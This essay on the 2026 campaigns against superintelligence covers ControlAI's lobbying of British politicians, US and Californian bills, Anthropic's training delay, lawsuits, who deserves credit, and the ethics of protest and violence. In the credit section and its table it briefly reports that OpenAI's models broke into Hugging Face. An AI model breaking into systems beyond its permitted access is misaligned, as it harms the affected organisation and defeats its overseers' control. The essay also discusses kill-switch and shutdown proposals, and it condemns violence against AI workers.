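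Some people joined the December march in London for local reasons. Camilla Royle of Socialist Worker reported that 35 people had come by coach from north Devon, where a company plans a huge data center and battery site near Great Torrington. One of them said hundreds of people had joined public meetings about it. A councillor who farms there was worried about water after a dry year. Residents have an advantage over people who fear superintelligence, because they can see the field in question and know which officials will decide on the plan.

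The campaigns against data centers and against superintelligence overlap less than they appear to at the marches. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centers, because it thinks they don't address the risk of extinction. A Devon farmer who opposes a local data center might not object to superintelligence built elsewhere.

### How did three people win over 125 politicians?

ControlAI's most productive work in Britain involved hardly any members of the public. In December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament, its staff began writing to politicians to ask for meetings. There they explained the risk of extinction and asked the politicians to sign a public statement. Later they asked signatories to speak out and take action in Parliament.

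By May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work. These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who got most of their campaign data from ControlAI.

The statement relies directly on researchers' warnings, citing the Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders who have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It also asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A politician can sign without personally predicting extinction or supporting the ban that ControlAI wants, which makes the 125 signatures easier to explain and a little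 less impressive.

About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. If all 160 meetings were with such politicians, 78 signed after a meeting and nearly 50 signed in some other way. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to the public's emails. By these estimates, ControlAI gained one signature for about every two meetings and one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

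This rough estimate is one of the few real figures for what an email to a politician achieves. It may understate the effect, because some emails may have helped staff get a meeting. But a supporter who can meet her own member of Parliament (MP) for half an hour should probably do that before sending another email.

lgonza and the co-author measure the campaign's cost in staff, not money. Three people working for 16 months is four years of work. If a year of one person's work costs £80,000, which is an invented figure, the campaign cost £320,000, or about £2,600 per signature. But ControlAI employed between nine and 15 people over most of this time. If you count 12 of them for the full 16 months, the cost rises to about £10,000 per signature. That is too high, because many of them worked on other countries or other projects, but £2,600 is probably too low, because somebody had to build the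 email tools and deal with the press.

The signatures led to some activity in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. On March 18, 2026, MPs proposed an amendment, NC12, to a government cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with input from ControlAI, which he supports, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. It would also require a report on what might cause such emergencies, including superintelligence.

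When the assessment appeared in May, the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment. In October, the House of Commons Library found that Britain still had no law specifically on AI, according to CiudadCCS.

### Was that unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's outreach one of the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns they found in recent British political history. They are open about their conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They also conclude that the campaign deserves more money.

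In their comparison, ControlAI's total includes members of the Lords and of devolved legislatures, while the total for the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, includes only MPs. The next table therefore uses the assessment's figures but counts only MPs. Its last column divides the monthly rate by the number of staff working on Parliament.

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | MPs per month for each member of staff |
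|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 1.5–2.9 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

On this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. It also signed up about as many members of the Lords as MPs in the same period, but the table doesn't count them. Its subject was harder too. Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and most voters already wanted an EU referendum, but hardly any politicians had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The Big Ask mostly needed MPs to add their names to a list. So ControlAI did well for a small group with a strange message, which is a more modest claim than the one in the assessment.

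The assessment's estimate that ControlAI won over about 8.9% of all parliamentarians is also too high. The Commons has 650 members, the Lords has more than 700 and the devolved legislatures have more than 250, so the 125 people it won over are less than 8% of the total. The assessment compares ControlAI only with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it doesn't show how a typical small campaign does.

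A more serious weakness is that signatures don't change the law by themselves. British governments decide which major bills Parliament spends time on, so 46 supportive MPs can't pass a bill that ministers don't want. AI companies also have much better access to ministers. lgonza and the co-author found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. They concede that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Some of these meetings were probably about practical matters such as where to build an office.

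The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since moved some way toward their position. On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing him to support international safeguards on superintelligence (IBTimes UK, *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The following week, PauseAI's supporters took the warnings to Downing Street, citing Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10% (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026).

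IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that at the end of November, Burnham urged world leaders to agree on safeguards and warned that AI could outpace human oversight. But Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. So the politicians who signed ControlAI's statement are still waiting for the binding regulation it calls for.

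### What has Congress done?

In the United States, warnings and incidents have led to many proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). But LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Sanders was still planning such a bill after Coxon's resignation. In a letter started on September 10, a member of the public already asks senators to cosponsor the bill, which fits the first account better. Sanders had called for a pause in August, so Coxon didn't give him the idea.

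The bipartisan talks in the Senate look more like a response to Coxon. On September 10, unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were working on an AI safety bill. According to LaCasse, the sources said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. They thought the senators might introduce it within a week and that it was the only realistic chance of an AI safety law before the November 3 elections. LaCasse thought that chance might be remote.

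The AI Kill Switch Act predates Coxon's warning, although Representative Ted Lieu repeated his case for a kill switch after the resignation. The bill was still in committee in late November, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. On December 5, the site that published Mills reported that Bill Gates was urging Congress to make AI legislation its top priority, which suggests that the senators' talks had not yet produced a major law.

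California has gone further. LaCasse reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety bills, neither of which contains a kill switch provision. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 2028, independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029, to keep unregistered firms from selling audits.

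These laws are a real change, but they shouldn't be credited to the September warnings, because California's legislature finished its regular work for the year on August 31, a week before Coxon resigned. Earlier warnings may have helped. After Newsom vetoed a stronger safety bill, legislators had two more years to hear from worried researchers, but also to hear from companies and see what AI could do.

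### What have companies done?

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company needed the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

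In September Amodei had written that pacing AI did not mean halting training, so the six-week training delay is a shift in what he was willing to do. But its effect may be small: forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay can have so little effect because the company's smaller experiments continue, and the January model isn't the only path to more dangerous models.

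Coxon wanted companies and governments to change the conditions of the race, and employees asked in "Pacing the Frontier" for help slowing it. A six-week delay by one company does neither, but if Anthropic loses little by waiting, its rivals will find it harder to argue that any delay would be ruinous.

In August 2025, about 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A few months later, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may not have caused this change, but the change addressed the critics' specific complaint, which is better evidence of influence than a vague promise to be careful.

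Campaigners have also gone to court. After Coxon resigned, the consumer group Public Citizen urged people to "believe the researchers and whistleblowers" in *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch After Dire Warnings*. It argued that voluntary pauses were not enough, because no federal agency could investigate a serious AI incident. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

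This use of the warnings is clever, since a company can't easily call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has described it. But if every honest estimate of the risk becomes evidence against the company, its lawyers could advise executives to stop giving estimates, and the public would learn less. Researchers who have left, like Hinton and Coxon, would still be free to speak.

### Who can take the credit?

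A politician who took up AI safety in the week of September 8, 2026 might have been responding to any or all of several events. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon resigned on September 8. The next day, according to LaCasse, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". An election was also eight weeks away.

The question is how likely the change would have been without the warning. If the warning can only have helped, the chance that it made the difference is:

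*(probability with the warning − probability without it) / probability with the warning*

Suppose the break-in and the election alone gave the Senate talks a 40% chance of starting in September, and Coxon raised it to 60%. Since the talks did start, there is a one in three chance that they wouldn't have without him. If the chance without him was only 20%, the one in three becomes two in three. Both sets of numbers are invented, and people who watched the same events could reasonably defend either.

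The shares of credit also don't have to add up to 100%. Senators may have taken Coxon seriously only because of the break-in, and noticed the break-in's importance only because of Coxon. If so, the talks depended on both, and giving each half the credit would understate each one's role.

What participants say can narrow this down, although some changes have nothing but their timing to connect them with a warning or a protest:

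| Change | Link to warnings or protests | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, backs a pause on September 9 | He names Coxon's resignation as a reason to act | His own video, reported by Common Dreams |
| Tens of thousands join PauseAI UK's campaign | Its director says Coxon made the message "click" | An organizer's opinion; Foot also mentions rogue AI agents |
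| Senate talks on a safety bill | Coxon's resignation largely motivated them | Unnamed sources close to the talks |
| Amendment NC12 in Britain | ControlAI recruited supporters and helped with the draft | ControlAI and its allies |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | It cites company leaders' warnings | Claims Journal's report on the case |
| Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions | They concern the break-in at Hugging Face, not a warning | His letter, reported by LaCasse |
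| Burnham calls for global safeguards | He spoke nine days after PauseAI's march | Timing only |
| Anthropic delays its next model | The announcement came 11 days after a protest at its headquarters | Timing only; Amodei gives other reasons |

Participants' accounts aren't fully reliable either. El-Sayed was running for office and had published a plan for an AI regulator in July, so Coxon may have strengthened a view El-Sayed already held. Amodei had reasons not to say that protesters had influenced him, especially since he had new shareholders to reassure. A senator's aide who credits a famous resignation may be doing so because it gives a reporter a better story than months of discussion would.

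None of the politicians or executives in the table credits a march. Marches may still be useful, because politicians seldom admit to giving in to a crowd, and a march may matter mainly by keeping volunteers involved. There is better evidence that ordinary voters had some influence. Representative Bill Foster, who wants a select committee on AI, said that AI is consistently one of the top issues voters raise with him back home. He, too, has an interest in saying so, but other members of Congress hear from their own voters and can judge whether he's right.

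A campaign could get much stronger evidence by giving up some control over whom it approaches. ControlAI could randomly choose 100 of 200 MPs it has never contacted, offer them a briefing this year, and offer the rest one next year. Both groups would read the same headlines about break-ins and resignations in the meantime. If the first 100 then spoke and voted differently on AI from the rest, the briefings would be the likely reason.

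## How far may people go, and whom may they blame?

Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years may feel that lobbying politicians is too slow. Breaking windows is normally wrong, but you may break one to get a child out of a burning house. If everyone on Earth is in danger, it can seem that there is hardly any limit on what a protester may do. According to *You can't trust violence*, an essay from April 2026, people who don't share the fear sometimes taunt campaigners by saying that anyone who really believed in extinction would be bombing AI companies.

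Nearly all the researchers and groups who warn that AI could cause human extinction reject the inference that this risk justifies violence. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, written soon after an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, calls such acts "morally wrong" and treats their effect on the campaign as secondary. PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters adds that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message".

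In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, online by mid-April 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that violence couldn't stop AI. He says a ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet. If one researcher dropped out, another would soon make a different advance, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. He compares a desperate campaigner to the parent of a sick child, and says that however sure the parent is of the diagnosis, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer".

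He's right about how the industry works, but this shouldn't be the only argument against violence, since it would allow violence wherever violence did work. It also fits badly with campaigners' message to everyone else that even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe is a reason to act. Someone who multiplies a tiny chance by 8 billion lives can justify almost anything, as in Bostrom's story of the mugger. A firm rule against attacking people protects everyone from those who get the multiplication wrong. Anyone who concludes from a private estimate that he should kill somebody is far more likely to be mistaken than to have found an exception to that rule.

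The usual permission to use force in defense of others doesn't cover attacking an AI engineer. It applies only when an attack is imminent, peaceful means wouldn't stop it, and force would. An engineer on her way to work isn't about to kill anyone, people can still press Congress for a law, and her company would replace her and continue the work.

Yudkowsky does want governments to use force if necessary. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and critics have accused him of inciting violence ever since. He answers that lawful force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government can avoid attack by complying with a treaty, but nobody can comply with the private rules of a stranger who might attack them. This difference is real, but a lawful airstrike would still be dangerous.

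There is also some evidence that violence works less often than nonviolence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. As *You can't trust violence* concedes, those campaigns were for independence or a change of regime, not a law on AI. Groups may also turn to violence when they are already losing, which would make it look less effective than it is. But the essay gives more direct reasons to expect a backlash. Attacks would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent, and encourage officials to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder.

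The same essay counts attacks on property, though not graffiti, as violence, partly because a fire in an empty building can still kill someone. A few cases of arson and tree spiking were enough to get environmentalists called "ecoterrorists", although the vast majority never did anything of the kind.

### When may protesters break the law?

A hunger strike usually breaks no law. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, refused food outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week because of his health, and later called for a march on San Francisco's City Hall.

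A hunger strike, like Jacob Coxon's decision to leave before he received his shares, is good evidence that a person is sincere, but not that they are right. It also puts pressure on a company that has little to do with argument, since managers may give in to avoid blame for a death. People could use that pressure as easily for a bad cause as for a good one. Trazzi's demand was at least modest, since Hassabis could have met it in one sentence.

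On November 19, 2026, protesters broke the law at Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people had gathered on the day the company's shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Coxon was there, that David Krueger spoke, and that some of the crowd wanted a ban on AI that designs its own successor. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reports that by mid-afternoon police had handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Pho adds that Anthropic's paperwork for the share sale had warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

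Philosophers call this kind of protest civil disobedience. John Rawls, who also argued for the duty to support just institutions, defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. He thought protesters should normally have tried lawful means first and should accept the legal consequences. The blockade passes some of these tests more easily than others:

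| Test | In favor of the blockade | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | They blocked the main doors in daylight, in front of reporters | Nothing |
| Nonviolent | Police handcuffed them for blocking doors, not for hurting anyone | They stopped other people from going where they had a right to go |
| Lawful means tried | Campaigners had marched, petitioned and lobbied for years | Bills were before Congress, and a lawsuit against the companies was a week old |
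| Penalty accepted | They stayed until police arrested them | The penalty looked small: police said they would get a ticket and a court date |

The hardest test to apply is whether campaigners have exhausted lawful means. They can always send another petition, so they can never prove that they have. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years also has less time to wait than someone who expects it in 20. But if campaigners could skip lawful means whenever they felt short of time, the test would restrain only people who weren't very worried.

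Rawls also wanted the injustice to be clear, so that protesters could appeal to principles that most citizens already share. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 could do that, and they broke the rule they objected to. No law against self-improving AI exists yet, so protesters who want one have to break a law they don't object to. Their case also rests on a forecast that experts dispute. In the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a critic argues that without a scientific consensus like the one on climate change, people who blockade an AI company will look like a "doomsayer caricature".

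The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1979 that people have no general right to civil disobedience in a state that lets them vote, speak and organize, although particular acts may still be justified. This is a strong objection to civil disobedience by Californians frustrated by political defeats, but it applies less to people in other countries, who may die from a decision made in San Francisco and have no vote there.

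In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the social psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading about extreme tactics such as blocking a highway, even though such tactics attract attention. A few people in a doorway for part of an afternoon do much less harm than a blocked highway. It is reasonable to think they were permitted to do it, but hard to argue that anyone else had a duty to join them.

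Stop AI's history shows how people can come to exceed these limits. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Stop AI's two founders had belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. In December 2025, police booked one of the founders, Reichstadter, into jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

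### Has anyone attacked an AI company because of the warnings?

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". According to Goldman, the co-founder had allegedly assaulted a leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing the following April.

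On April 10, 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas who had allegedly gone on to threaten OpenAI's headquarters. Federal authorities say he had come to kill Altman. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

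The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His public defender said he was having a mental health crisis and called the case a "property crime, at best", and the judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation, according to ABC News. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026), and no court had yet decided what he did or why.

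Investigators have linked one attack to a fear of extinction, based on the suspect's own writing, but they haven't shown that any particular person's warning led to it. Goldman reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, including one that said "it's time to actually act". PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him.

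### Does strong language share the blame?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalize young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but says Elmore is "raising the stakes about doom". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, disagrees. He thinks it's wrong to blame violent acts on the mere existence of campaign groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment and push a few toward extremes.

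After the attack on his home, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replies that he and other chief executives have talked about AI in existential terms for a decade. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If frightening language makes a speaker responsible for violence, then Altman is partly responsible for the attack himself, which seems absurd.

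Weiss-Blatt is probably right that warnings carry some risk. Any message about mortal danger that reaches enough people will reach some who are unstable, and this is just as true of a warning about a pandemic. As a hypothetical example, if 100 million people saw a warning and one in every 50 million responded with violence, there would be two attackers. Yudkowsky adds that the risk of violence is no evidence that a warning is false, since a fact can be true even if it upsets someone.

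Speakers can choose what they say alongside the warning. If they say that everyone is about to die, that particular people are murderers and that politics is hopeless, they have made most of an argument for violence, even if they never draw the conclusion. The same warning is much safer when the speaker clearly condemns violence and gives listeners something lawful to do that might work. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". A speaker who omits the condemnation or the lawful alternative may deserve some criticism, but the attacker is still responsible for the attack.

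People other than campaigners also need to choose their words carefully. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi was most frightened by comments on Instagram, where members of the public cheered the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### Should campaigners condemn the people who build AI?

Even campaigners with the same position on violence disagree about whom to blame. In 2026 PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, which had separate staff and funding. The dispute was about how Holly Elmore, who set up PauseAI US, talks about people. She forbids lawbreaking as firmly as PauseAI does. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she writes that she founded the group out of a deeply felt obligation to help protect sentient creatures.

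Elmore has written that it is wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them, or to be friends with people who have a stake in endangering humanity. She thinks people in the industry find polite criticism too easy to ignore. She has also argued for something like the Nuremberg trials for those who build superintelligence. PauseAI said it was willing to point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. Da Rui and Fournes had already written in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI US had a different leadership and approach.

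PauseAI's reasoning goes too far if it means that harsh judgments of character are a form of violence. People have to judge character to decide whom to trust, and they judge it largely by what others have done. If a chief executive breaks a safety promise, campaigners should be able to say that his next promise deserves less trust. A better reason for restraint is that campaigners usually know what someone did but know much less about why. An AI worker may think the danger is imaginary, or believe that her work reduces it. She may be mistaken, but she is less to blame than someone who expects a catastrophe and helps bring it closer for the money.

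The argument for condemning individual workers starts from the size of the risk. Most people would call a chemist reckless if he carried on with an experiment that he thought had a 10% chance of killing the whole town. If campaigners describe AI workers only as nice people in a difficult position, listeners may conclude that the campaigners don't believe their own warning. Condemnation could also make the work less attractive, since admiration is part of the reward for joining a famous AI company.

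That last effect is probably small at first, since a company can easily replace a few students who turn down its jobs. It would lose far more if the work became so shameful that good replacements were hard to find, but a few angry posts are unlikely to achieve that.

Some of Elmore's defenders hope that a harsh group will make a moderate one look reasonable, which scholars call a radical flank effect. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. But the public has to be able to tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when both are called PauseAI. Anyone who values both approaches therefore has a reason to welcome the split. The shared name also made at least one supporter in Britain hesitate to join PauseAI, because they assumed it endorsed Elmore's approach.

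The argument for treating workers as possible allies is that they know things campaigners need. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks gave the public better evidence about Anthropic than any outsider could have, and more than 1,000 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". People who expect to go on trial if a pause succeeds have a strong reason to prevent one. It would also be unfair to try people for conduct that was legal at the time. Some who want prosecutions, though, say they want only trials in independent courts under existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment. Governments can avoid the problem by passing a law now and punishing only those who break it afterward.

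Campaigners can tell an engineer that her work is wrong and ask her to stop, but they should make the case in terms she could one day agree with. Coxon, for example, was still helping to make Anthropic's models more capable in August 2026, and by November he was protesting outside its headquarters. Campaigners should save their harshest criticism for executives, who decide what the company builds and can answer in public.
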